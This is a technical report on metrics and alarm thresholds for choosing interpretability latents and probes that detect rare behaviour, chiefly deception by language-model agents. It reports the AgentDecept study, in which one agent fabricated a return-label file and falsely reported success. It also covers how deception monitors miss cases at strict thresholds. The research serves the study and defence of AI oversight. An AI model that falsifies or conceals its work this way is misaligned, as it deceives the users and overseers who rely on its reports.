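AUROC and the equally weighted d′ don't change when positives become rarer, because both compare the positives' activations with the negatives' activations regardless of how many examples are in each class. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows this with 100 positives and 100 negatives drawn from bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart. A second set contains the same positives and 99 copies of each negative. Both sets have the same ROC curve, but AP is lower for the second. In a similar comparison, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) reports that AP fell from 0.918 to 0.463 when the share of positives went from 50% to 5%.

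AP falls less steeply for a unit with graded activations than for the on/off latent. The bell-curve unit with d′ = 3 has an AP of about 0.98 at a base rate of 50%, 0.68 at 1% and 0.15 at 0.01%. Its highest activations are almost all positives even when positives are rare, so a stricter threshold can exclude most false positives, which isn't possible with the on/off latent. The AP of 0.15 is 1,500 times the chance level, although it may look poor.

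AP still depends on the base rate after you subtract the chance level. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) compares US states using (AP − π)/(1 − π), which it describes as prevalence-neutral. This rescaling sets chance to 0 and a perfect ranking to 1, but scores in between still change with the base rate. For the on/off latent in the table, the rescaled score is 0.73 on balanced data, 0.32 at a base rate of 1% and below 0.006 at 0.01%.

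Cohen's d instead rises as positives become rarer, because its pooled standard deviation increasingly reflects the negatives, whose activations vary less. If the two classes had equal spreads, it would not change. A third variant of d′ would still change, because it divides by the standard deviation of all activations together, which includes the gap between the classes. *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (2026) gives the factor between the two scales as √(1 + π(1 − π)d′²), where π is the base rate. A unit with d′ = 3 on the within-class scale would therefore score 1.66 on a balanced set and almost exactly 3 at one in 10,000. Code that standardizes every unit's activations before comparing means uses this variant, perhaps without its author noticing.

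As the base rate falls, mutual information falls mainly because its upper bound, the label's entropy, falls. Dividing by that entropy removes only part of the dependence on the base rate. The latent in the table removes 51% of the uncertainty about the label on balanced data, 48% at a base rate of 1% and 28% at 0.01%.

### Reweighting an enriched set

Researchers who have only an enriched set can estimate what a unit would do at a realistic base rate. They keep the measured recall and false positive rate and put the target π into the precision formula. For AP they do this at every threshold:

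AP at π = Σ (TPR_k − TPR_{k−1}) × precision_k(π)

Abbasi and colleagues use this version, which they credit to Siblini and colleagues, and report it for attack rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. It is equivalent to giving each positive a weight of 1 and each negative a weight of

w = (1 − π)/π × n₁/n₀

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives in the enriched set. With 100 of each and a target of 1%, w is 99, the number of copies in the experiment above. The same weights work for MI, where they multiply the counts, and for Cohen's d, where they enter the pooled variance.

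At very low base rates, the weight on each negative becomes very large. With 1,000 positives, 1,000 negatives and a target base rate of one in 10,000, each negative counts as much as 9,999 positives. If 750 positives have higher activations than every negative, the estimated precision at a threshold just below those 750 is 100%. If one negative moves above the threshold, the estimate falls to 750/(750 + 9,999), or 7%, and a second negative roughly halves that. Even with no negatives above the threshold, the precision is uncertain. Zero flags among 1,000 negatives is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false positive rate anywhere from 0 to 0.3%, and therefore with a precision anywhere from 100% down to 2.4%.

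More data makes the estimate of precision more reliable, but only slowly. The FIBS collection of falsehoods is large for this field, with about 81,500 negatives. At one positive in 10,000 and a recall of 75%, a unit needs a false positive rate of 0.0075% to reach 50% precision. At that rate it would flag about six of the FIBS negatives, so few that chance alone leaves a range of roughly 32% to 74% for the precision.

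Wrong labels distort the score more than chance does. An estimated 0.74% of the labels in FIBS are wrong. If the error rate is the same in both classes, about 600 of the "negatives" are really positives, and a good unit will rank them high. A unit that is active on 75% of true positives and never on a true negative would flag about 450 of these mislabeled transcripts, and the reweighted estimate of its precision would be 1.3% when the true value is 100%. A person should read the highest-scoring negatives before anyone trusts a bad reweighted score.

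Reweighting also assumes that the negatives in the dataset differ from those in real traffic only in number. Abbasi and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the share of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that a detector easily mistakes for attacks. With the detector, the threshold and the 2% attack rate held fixed, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. The right share depends on the deployment, and a researcher who builds an enriched set by hand usually has to guess it.

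### The dispute over AUROC and average precision

Papers on rare classes have long recommended precision-recall curves and the area under them, which AP approximates, over ROC curves and AUROC, often citing Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015). *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for imbalanced data, repeats the warning that AUROC can mislead because the abundant normal samples may dominate its value. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* uses AP as its main measure for much the same reason.

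This advice is partly right. The false positive rate divides by the number of negatives, so 9,999 false flags can appear on a ROC curve as a rate of only 1%. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) makes the point more carefully, noting that AUROC is based on rates and does not reflect the absolute number of errors. The claim that abundant negatives dominate AUROC is harder to defend, because adding 99 copies of every negative does not change AUROC.

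McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute the general preference for AP. They start by writing both scores in the same form. Use each positive's own activation t as a threshold, and average over the positives:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AP = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all examples flagged at t]

The base rate is the same for every model tested on one dataset, so the only difference from AUROC that can affect a comparison is the division by the firing rate, the share of examples flagged. At a strict threshold the firing rate is small, so dividing by it gives the false positives there more weight, whereas AUROC weights all false positives equally.

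The paper's second theorem shows how correcting a single mistake, defined as a negative ranked directly above a positive, changes each score. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the list, but raises AP more when they are nearer the top. In a list of 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, every such swap adds about 0.000001 to AUROC. A swap at ranks 1 and 2 adds 0.005 to AP. A swap at ranks 1,000 and 1,001 that involves the 80th positive adds about 6,000 times less.

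Choosing AP therefore means deciding which mistakes matter, and McDermott and colleagues argue that this decision should depend on how the model will be used, whether or not positives are rare. They recommend AUROC for comparing models whose use is not yet known, and for uses such as early cancer screening, where a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm. They recommend AP for information retrieval and for cases where false positives are expensive, such as when only the most promising molecules in a library of drug candidates go on to costly laboratory tests.

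The advice from McDermott and colleagues fits the individual stages of a search for dangerous features better than it fits the search as a whole. Reviewing a latent's top results is close to the retrieval case. An analyst who reads the top 20 texts never sees the negatives further down, and neither does a reviewer with time for 50 flagged transcripts a day. AP rewards a unit for having few negatives at the top of the list, which is the only part either of them reads. Using a broad latent to filter traffic before a closer review is more like cancer screening, because the later review can discard a false flag but cannot recover a miss. In a first pass over a million latents, the latents take the place of the models in the paper's guidance. Researchers often don't know yet how they will use the top-scoring latents, and in that situation the guidance favors AUROC.

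When a dataset mixes several kinds of example, AP can also favor the kinds with more positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and a combined AUROC of about 0.85, then repeatedly corrected whichever mistake raised the chosen score most. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups together, while choosing by AP improved it almost entirely in the group with more positives. In a variant that picked the best of 15 random reshufflings at each step, choosing by AP even made the ranking in the rarer group worse. Tests on four public datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar base rates and clearer results where the rates differed more. A deception dataset may well have this structure. If half of its role-play transcripts are positive but only 1% of its coding transcripts are, AP will tend to favor units that sort the role-play well,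 although a developer may be more worried about the coding cases.

The preference for AP had spread widely with little support. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that expressed it. Of these, 167 gave no citation for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not support that preference.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, go further than McDermott and colleagues and see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". In their view, the area under the precision-recall curve has no clear interpretation and mixes how well a model separates the classes with the consequences of its errors. They concede that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some uses outside medicine, so the precision-recall measure may still suit retrieval. They also say that no AUROC value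 is high enough to make a model useful, and they recommend adding a separate measure that weighs the consequences of errors.

*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) instead recommends the area under the precision-recall curve as the first choice for evaluating methods that guess which missing connections in a network are real. With ten negatives per positive, this score and AUROC often disagreed about which methods were better. The disagreement shows that the choice of score matters, but not which score is right. Abbasi and colleagues cite McDermott and colleagues and report both scores.

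Work on SAEs has not settled on one score either. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) test how much information a single latent carries about a class, using the area under the precision-recall curve for image models and AUROC for language models. Their own method scores 0.52 on one image model and 0.73 on one language model, but these numbers are not comparable because the two metrics have different chance levels.

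Switching from AUROC to AP does little by itself to prevent misleading scores when the search uses enriched data. The unit with d′ = 3 scores 0.98 on both when half the transcripts are positive. AP reveals the problem only after someone reweights it to a realistic base rate, and the reweighted score then depends on a few top-scoring negatives.

### Concept detection at 50% and at 1%

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark from Stanford's natural language processing group, shows how real SAE latents perform when positives become scarcer. It tests how well various methods detect 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, at two layers each. The concepts come from published labels of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept has 144 synthetic training examples and about 72 test examples, half of them positive. A second version adds 3,600 negatives, which lowers the share of positives to about 1%.

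The main results use AUROC. The benchmark also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each version of the test uses the threshold that gives it the highest F1. The values in the table are averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

| Method | How it detects a concept | AUROC | F1, balanced | F1, about 1% positive |
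|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Direction between the two class means | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Probe | Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | Direction trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Prompt | A language model rates the text from 0 to 2 | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| SAE-A | Latent with the best AUROC on training data | 0.917 | not reported | not reported |
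| Bag of words | Word counts, no activations | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| SAE | Latent whose published label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

The SAE latents do badly in both versions, and their F1 of 0.74 on balanced data makes them look better than they are. Flagging every passage in that data gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, so the latents do only slightly better. At a 1% base rate, flagging every passage gives an F1 of 0.02. The latents' 0.28 is well above that but far below the 0.69 to 0.75 of the three supervised directions. Of the 32 measures Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, only F1 failed both of their tests, because a model with the correct probabilities does not always get the best F1 and the score does not properly weigh how bad different errors are.

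Some of the failure comes from the latents' automatically generated labels. *AxBench* notes that they tend to describe individual tokens and miss abstract concepts. Choosing the latent by its AUROC on the training examples instead of by its label raises the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. This is good evidence for searching with labeled examples, at least when half of them are positive.

*AxBench* concludes that the order of the methods does not change substantially between the two versions, and mostly only methods close in rank swap positions. But the gaps between their scores change a great deal. Prompting is only 0.013 below DiffMean on AUROC, but at 1% positives its F1 is 0.48, compared with 0.75 for DiffMean. Prompting's coarse ratings probably explain part of this, because the threshold cannot be raised above the top rating to remove more false positives. Stanford NLP's *Concept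 detection leaderboard* ranks the methods by AUROC alone, so a reader who sees only the leaderboard would think prompting and DiffMean perform almost equally well.

The F1 comparison leaves out SAE-A, the method most like the search in this field, and its F1 is hard to guess from its AUROC. Bag of words has almost the same AUROC as SAE-A, but its score drops to 0.53 on F1. Prompting has a slightly higher AUROC and drops further. DiffMean's AUROC is only 0.025 above SAE-A's, yet its F1 is 0.75.

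## When do the four scores pick different units?

The scores disagree on the narrow and broad latents from the earlier example. The broad latent fires on 95 of the 100 positives but also on 990 negatives, and it has the higher AUROC (0.93 against 0.70). The narrow latent fires on 40 positives and no negatives, and it has the higher AP (0.41 against 0.08). Their mutual information is almost identical. A second invented pair shows that the ranking can also change as the behavior becomes rarer.

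### One pair of latents at two base rates

Latent A is active on every transcript. Its activations are normally distributed with a mean of 5 on negatives and 7 on positives, and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, so d′ is 2. Latent B is active on 30% of positives and one in 100,000 negatives, always at the same value, and is zero otherwise.

The on/off formula gives B an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.00001), or 0.65. B's variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on positives and almost zero on negatives, so its equally weighted d′ is 0.3/√(0.21/2), or 0.93. The table gives MI in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) to simplify the algebra below.

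| Score | A, π = 50% | B, π = 50% | A, π = 0.01% | B, π = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| d′, classes weighted equally | 2.0 | 0.93 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| AP | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.009 | 0.225 |
| MI | 0.34 nats | 0.12 nats | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ nats | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ nats |
| Cohen's d, pooled by counts | 2.0 | 0.93 | 2.0 | 54 |

On balanced data, A beats B on every score. When one example in 10,000 is positive, A still has the higher AUROC and equally weighted d′, but B has a slightly higher MI and a much higher AP and Cohen's d.

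In a million transcripts with 100 positives, B would be on for 30 positives and about 10 negatives, so a reviewer who read all 40 would find 30 real cases. The 40 transcripts with the highest activations of A would contain only two or three real cases, and a reviewer reading in order of A's activation would need about 5,800 transcripts to find 30. But B would miss the other 70 positives, while a threshold of 6 on A would catch 84 of the 100, along with about 159,000 negatives, so A would still suit a first filter.

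As positives become rarer, B overtakes A at a base rate of about 11% on Cohen's d, about 1.3% on AP, and between 0.2% and 0.1% on MI. B never overtakes A on AUROC or the equally weighted d′.

B's advantage also depends on its false positive rate, which researchers cannot measure with a small dataset. At one positive in 10,000, B scores higher than A on AP only if B is active on fewer than about 0.1% of negatives, and higher on MI only if B is active on fewer than about 0.015%. To be 95% confident that B scores higher, researchers would need to find no activations in about 3,000 negatives for AP and about 20,000 for MI.

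### What mutual information measures when positives are rare

MI has a simple form at low base rates, which explains why B overtakes A and why its lead is small. Write p₁(x) and p₀(x) for how often activation x occurs among positives and among negatives, and p(x) for how often it occurs overall. Then

I = π Σ p₁(x) ln[p₁(x)/p(x)] + (1 − π) Σ p₀(x) ln[p₀(x)/p(x)]

When positives are very rare, almost all transcripts are negatives, so p is nearly the same as p₀. The second sum then shrinks with the square of π and drops out, which leaves

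I ≈ π × D, where D = Σ p₁(x) ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the positive distribution from the negative one. For each positive, we divide how common its activation is among positives by how common it is among negatives, and D is the average logarithm of these ratios. Because π is the same for every unit in a dataset, ranking units by MI amounts to ranking them by D.

For two bell curves with equal spreads, D is d′²/2, so A has a D of 2 nats. B has two terms, one for positives on which it is on and one for positives on which it is silent:

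D = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.00001) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.99999) = 3.09 − 0.25 = 2.84 nats

Multiplying by a base rate of one in 10,000 gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for A, which matches the table, and 2.84 × 10⁻⁴ for B, which is about 10% too high. The approximation assumes that positives are rare at every activation level, but they make up three quarters of the transcripts where B is on. At a base rate of one in a million, they make up only 3% of those transcripts, and the approximation is accurate to within 1% for both latents.

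The logarithm limits how much B's very low false positive rate raises its MI. If that rate fell another tenfold, to one in a million, D would rise by about a quarter (0.3 × ln 10, or 0.69 nats). At a base rate of one in a million, the same improvement would raise B's AP almost eightfold, from 0.009 to 0.07. AUROC would barely change, because a positive that outranks 99.999% of negatives already contributes almost the maximum. MI is therefore more sensitive than AUROC, and much less sensitive than AP, to further reductions in an already low false positive rate.

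### A similar conflict in a real dictionary

A particle physics study has a close counterpart to A and B. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from light pulses in Antarctic ice. The detector marks pulses it did not fully digitize as auxiliary, and these are more prone to noise. The team looked for latents that respond to "clean" events, which have few auxiliary pulses, and for latents that respond to events with mostly auxiliary pulses.

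For each latent, the team reported AUROC and enrichment. Enrichment is the share of positives among the top 1% of activations divided by the share of positives among all events.

| Latent | Positive class | AUROC | Enrichment in top 1% | Active on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Auxiliary | 0.832 | 7.1× | 49% of events | Accepted |
| 261 | Auxiliary | 0.661 | 19.0× | 2.4% | Rejected |
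| 640 | Clean | 0.913 | 15.4× | 14% | Accepted |
| 946 | Clean | 0.601 | 15.2× | 1.4% | Rejected |
| 973 | Clean | 0.561 | 2.1× | 41% | Not accepted as a feature |

Latents 195 and 261 resemble A and B. Latent 195 is active on about half of all events and has the higher AUROC, while latent 261 is rarely active and has a much purer top 1%. The team's rule for a main candidate required an AUROC of at least 0.75. A latent with recall r can have an AUROC of at most (1 + r)/2, so this rule excludes every latent that is inactive on more than half of the positives, even if it is never active on negatives. The formula also implies that latent 261 is active on at least 32% of the positives.

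The team also recomputed AUROC after matching positives and negatives on other properties, such as the number of pulses and the total light. Latent 261's AUROC hardly changed, falling to 0.642, so these properties don't explain its high enrichment. Latent 946's fell to 0.510, close to chance. Latent 946 had nearly the same enrichment as latent 640, the best latent for clean events, so a pure top 1% can also come from a confound.

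Among the leading latents for clean events, latent 973 had the largest difference in mean activation, but its AUROC was only 0.561. Ranking by mean difference without dividing by a standard deviation would have put it first.

These results show that the scores lead to different choices among real latents, but not that AUROC led to a better one. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained three more SAEs with different random seeds, the closest counterpart of latent 195 failed at least one check in two of them, and the third had no counterpart. The team did not report the same test for latent 261.

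### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Researchers ran into this problem before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared selectivity measures on about 5,200 units of AlexNet, an early network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

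Two measures from earlier papers made many units look highly selective. One takes the 60 photographs that activate a unit most and reports the largest share that belongs to a single category. The other, class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), compares a unit's mean activation on its favored category, μ₁, with its mean on everything else, μ₀:

CCMAS = (μ₁ − μ₀)/(μ₁ + μ₀)

In one layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, while only 14 had a top-60 share above 0.9. Many more units have a high CCMAS because it depends only on the ratio of the two means. If a unit's activations are never negative, its CCMAS approaches 1 as its mean on negatives approaches zero. Latent B would score 0.9999. A latent with the same false positive rate that was active on only 0.1% of positives would still score 0.98.

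One AlexNet unit had a CCMAS of 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 photographs showed Monarch butterflies. That share is above the 0.75 cutoff an earlier study used to call a unit an object detector. But the data contained 1,241 Monarchs, so the 59 were about 5% of them, and the unit was completely inactive on 72 others. When the threshold was strict enough to exclude every other category, the best recall of any unit in the network was 8%, for another butterfly unit.

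Gale and colleagues also lowered the first unit's threshold to the point that maximizes recall minus the false positive rate, where this difference was 0.82. They report that more than 99% of the photographs above that threshold did not show a Monarch. They call this a false alarm rate, but in this report's terms it is one minus precision, which depends heavily on rarity. Only one photograph in 581 showed a Monarch, so a false positive rate of 10% would put about 72,000 other photographs above the threshold, compared with at most 1,241 of Monarchs. On a balanced set, the same difference of 0.82 would mean a precision of at least 85%.

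They conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, though they concede that what counts as one is partly a matter of terminology. Under one standard they consider reasonable, a detector must have some threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. A meets this standard easily on balanced data, but at one positive in 10,000 neither invented latent does. B misses 70% of the positives, and a threshold on A that catches half of them produces about 455 false alarms per hit.

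The measures could even indicate different categories for the same unit. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activated each unit and asked volunteers to name any object they saw. For one unit, the volunteers saw dogs and the photograph with the highest activation showed a retriever, but the category with the highest mean activation was "monitor". In a search for deception, such a unit could rank high for one behavior by its top examples and for another by its mean activations.

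### Comparisons where the scores mostly agree

Other comparisons found much smaller differences, mostly on data where positives were fairly common. In their 2023 search, Gurnee and colleagues tested several ways of choosing neurons by training a new classifier on each selection and measuring its F1 on held-out text. The table averages the results over models and features, using the best layer for each.

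| How neurons were chosen | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 s |
| L1 regression | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 s |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 s |
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |

The F-statistic compares the variance between classes with the variance within them. For two classes, it equals Cohen's d squared times a constant that depends only on the class sizes, so it ranks neurons in the same order as the absolute value of Cohen's d. L1 regression fits weights to all the neurons together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of neurons of a given size, with a time limit of one minute.

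For a single neuron, mean difference, the F-statistic and MI perform almost equally well, but MI takes about 100 times as long as either of the others. L1 regression performs worst when picking one neuron but best when picking eight. A likely reason for its better result with eight is that it evaluates neurons jointly and can avoid picking several that carry the same information, which a ranking of individual neurons cannot do.

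This is good evidence that the choice among these scores matters little for neurons that track common features. It is much weaker evidence about rare behavior, because positives made up between 11% and 50% of the examples and the classifiers gave both classes equal total weight. The first filter, by mean difference, kept only 1,024 neurons per layer. In the largest model that was 6% of a layer, so the filter removed neurons with small mean differences before MI could be used to select them. The comparison doesn't include AUROC or AP, and similar average F1 doesn't show that the methods chose the same neurons.

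A few studies compared the lists themselves. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) ranked 768 neurons in a multilingual language model in three ways for grammatical properties such as number, then compared the top 100 from each ranking. Two random lists of that size would share about 13 neurons. The lists based on mean differences and on the weights of a linear probe usually overlapped more with each other than with the third, which came from a ranking that assumed bell-shaped activations. All three lists always shared more neurons than chance would produce.

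Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of selectivity for faces in an image network. Rankings by d′, by a t-test and by the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses the same statistic as AUROC, were similar. A ratio index that compares the response to faces with the response to other things gave a different ranking. It labeled up to 20% of individual units face-selective, compared with at most 3% for the other three, although the measures' different cutoffs must explain part of the gap. When each measure was used to choose 96 filters, classifiers trained on each set recognized individual people about equally well. This is only weak evidence that the measures found equally good face units, because telling people apart is a different task from telling faces from objects.

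For SAE latents, the evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues found substantial overlap among the top 100 latents ranked by Cohen's d, AUROC and a ratio of activation frequencies. *MoRFI* (2026) proposes choosing latents whose activation steadily rises or falls, and compares this method with ranking by mean difference in three language models. Every latent it chose had a mean difference in the expected direction, but equal-length lists from the two methods shared only 18% to 41% of their latents.

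A low overlap can also be misleading. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) searched 9,216 units of BERT, a small language model from 2018, for ones that distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators. Half of the texts for each generator were human. They selected units with two methods. The first kept every unit that had an individual AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3 and passed a strict significance test. The second used L1 regression. The Jaccard overlap (the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was between 0.05 and 0.19, and they conclude that the methods select largely different units.

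However, the lists had very different lengths. For GPT-4's text, the AUROC rule kept 491 units and L1 regression kept 74, so the overlap could not exceed 74/491, or 0.15, even if the longer list contained all of the shorter one. The reported overlap was 0.127, so about 64 of the 74 units were on both lists. For four of the six generators, roughly two thirds or more of the L1 choices were also on the AUROC list. GPT-2's text gives a fairer test of disagreement because the lists were nearly equal in length, with 86 and 85 units. They shared only about 15 units, where fewer than one would be expected by chance.

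Even this disagreement may have more to do with how the two methods treat redundant units than with AUROC as a score. L1 regression leaves out a unit that repeats what another chosen unit provides, while AUROC keeps both. Keeping near-duplicates is useful for researchers who want a complete list of candidates to inspect, but not for those building a small classifier.

### How much of the behavior a latent must cover

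We can compare latent B with latent A to see when the choice of score matters. The table shows the share of positives on which B must be active to tie with A under each score, if B's false positive rate stays at one in 100,000.

| Score | π = 50% | π = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84% | 84% |
| d′, classes weighted equally | 67% | 67% |
| AP | 84% | 3.5% |
| MI | 69% | 24% |
| Cohen's d, pooled by counts | 67% | 0.7% |

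A latent this clean ranks above A on all four scores at both base rates if it is active on at least 85% of positives, so the choice of score matters little for such strong units. On balanced data, the scores rank the two units differently only when the latent is active on between 67% and 84% of positives. At one positive in 10,000, that range widens to between 0.7% and 84%.

A latent for one particular way of hiding a mistake would probably fall in that wide range. If it were active on 10% of the cover-ups, it would rank above A on AP and below A on AUROC and MI. The low threshold for Cohen's d is risky, though, because 1% of 100 positives is a single transcript, and a latent active on only that transcript could rank above A.

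## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates, but an alarm operates at only one. Half of that range covers thresholds that flag more than half of all honest transcripts, while thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of them add at most 0.01 to the score. A unit could rank 1% of honest transcripts above every positive and still have an AUROC of 0.99. Used as an alarm, it would catch nothing until it had raised about 10,000 false flags per million transcripts.

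### Weighing misses against false alarms

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much each kind of error costs. Take all the transcripts on which a unit has activation x. Among N transcripts, they include N·π·p₁(x) positives and N·(1 − π)·p₀(x) negatives, where p₁ and p₀ are how often that activation occurs in each class. Flagging them causes one false alarm for each negative, and leaving them alone causes one miss for each positive. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

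p₁(x)/p₀(x) > (1 − π)/π × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The left side is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose that one transcript in 10,000 is positive, that a false alarm takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, and that the developer would spend 10,000 minutes (about a month of full-time work) to avoid a miss. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed 9,999/1,000, or about 10.

Suppose a unit's activations on positives and negatives follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The likelihood ratio at z standard deviations above the negatives' mean is then exp(d′z − d′²/2). With d′ = 3, it reaches 10 at z = 2.27. The table shows how this unit's threshold changes with the weight given to a miss, at the same base rate.

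| One miss costs as much as | Likelihood ratio needed | False positive rate | Recall | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 9,999 | 0.0002% | 6% | 0.4 |
| 100 false alarms | 100 | 0.12% | 49% | 25 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 10 | 1.2% | 77% | 152 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 1 | 6.7% | 93% | 716 |

In the third row, only about one flag in 150 is correct, but the alarm is still worth running because one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Transcripts right at the threshold contain one positive per 1,000 negatives, and flagging transcripts with a lower ratio would do more harm than good. Transcripts with higher activations contain a higher proportion of positives.

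The threshold in the last row lies halfway between the two means, which gives the fewest errors on a balanced set. A team that tunes its threshold on balanced data and then applies it to traffic with one positive in 10,000 is treating a miss as 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without realizing it.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimizing a weighted sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate, with the most weight on false positives from harmless traffic. This amounts to the same rule, because the ratio of the two weights sets the likelihood ratio required to flag a prompt. Their two-stage version needs two thresholds, and a language model checks only the prompts whose scores fall between them.

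An on/off latent has only one usable threshold, so the rule determines whether to use the latent at all. Latent B from the earlier comparison is on for 30% of positives and one in 100,000 negatives, a likelihood ratio of 30,000. If one example in 10,000 is positive, that ratio justifies flagging examples where the latent is on, even if a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

### A probe with an AUROC of 0.979

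A recent test of deception probes shows that AUROC can reveal little about performance at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, with pressures that might lead them to misreport their work, such as a message claiming authority over the task or a tool failure. The benchmark has 477 such variants of 257 tasks. In one task, agents had to forward an email whose attached return label was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own "return label" file, sent it under the original filename and reported success.

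A language model judged each agent's report against a record of what the agent had seen and done. Among nine models, the share of deceptive runs ranged from 0% of 472 runs for Claude Opus 5 to 25% of 459 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the deceptive runs involved falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts. The others involved concealment of a known fact or evasive wording (equivocation).

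Zhang and colleagues then replayed transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained a linear probe on one layer's activations for each type of deception. They added synthetic dialogues because real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce. Each probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the transcript's score is the highest of these. The table gives the results on real transcripts from Gemini models.

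| Target | Positives / negatives | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe catches 7 of the 37 positives (19%) at the 1% threshold, 21 (57%) at 2% and all 37 at 5%. If the scores of positives and negatives followed two bell curves with the same AUROC, recall would be 71%, 79% and 89%. The probe does much worse than that at the strictest threshold and better at the most lenient one. Some honest passages evidently score higher than most false reports.

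The cost rule helps choose among the three thresholds. For each step to a looser threshold, dividing the added share of positives by the added share of negatives gives the average likelihood ratio of the newly flagged examples. If we treat the false positive rates as rates per transcript, the ratio is 19 for the first 1% of negatives, 38 for the next 1% and 14 for the next 3%. If one transcript in 10,000 is positive, a developer who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms needs a ratio of 10 and should use the 5% threshold. A developer who considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms needs a ratio of 100, so none of the three thresholds is worth using.

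For the rates in the table, Zhang and colleagues counted detections per transcript but false alarms per neutral turn. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, the three thresholds would flag about 15%, 28% and 56% of honest 16-turn transcripts.

The reported AUROC suggests that the strict thresholds do better than this. If the 1% threshold flags a share f of honest transcripts, AUROC cannot exceed 1 − 0.811f, because recall is at most 18.9% at every stricter threshold. An AUROC of 0.979 then implies that f is below about 3%. This holds only if the AUROC was computed from the same whole-transcript scores, in which case the false alarms must cluster in a few transcripts. The argument sets no limit at the 5% threshold, because recall there is already 100%. No other threshold has perfect recall, and the share of honest transcripts it flags could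 be near 5% or above 50%.

Recall is also uncertain because there are only 37 positives. The 95% confidence interval is 9% to 34% for 7 of 37, 41% to 71% for 21 of 37, and about 91% to 100% for 37 of 37. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because some transcripts may come from variants of the same task and the thresholds themselves are estimates. Even so, the large rise in recall between 1% and 5% is very unlikely to be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high AUROC does not ensure high recall when false alarms must be rare, and they describe the probe experiment as preliminary.

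### Scores for the thresholds that matter

Researchers who know roughly how many false alarms they can accept can build that limit into the score, most directly by using recall at a fixed false positive rate, as in *AgentDecept*. *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) calls it "unscientific" to discuss either rate without the other, because lowering a threshold usually raises both.

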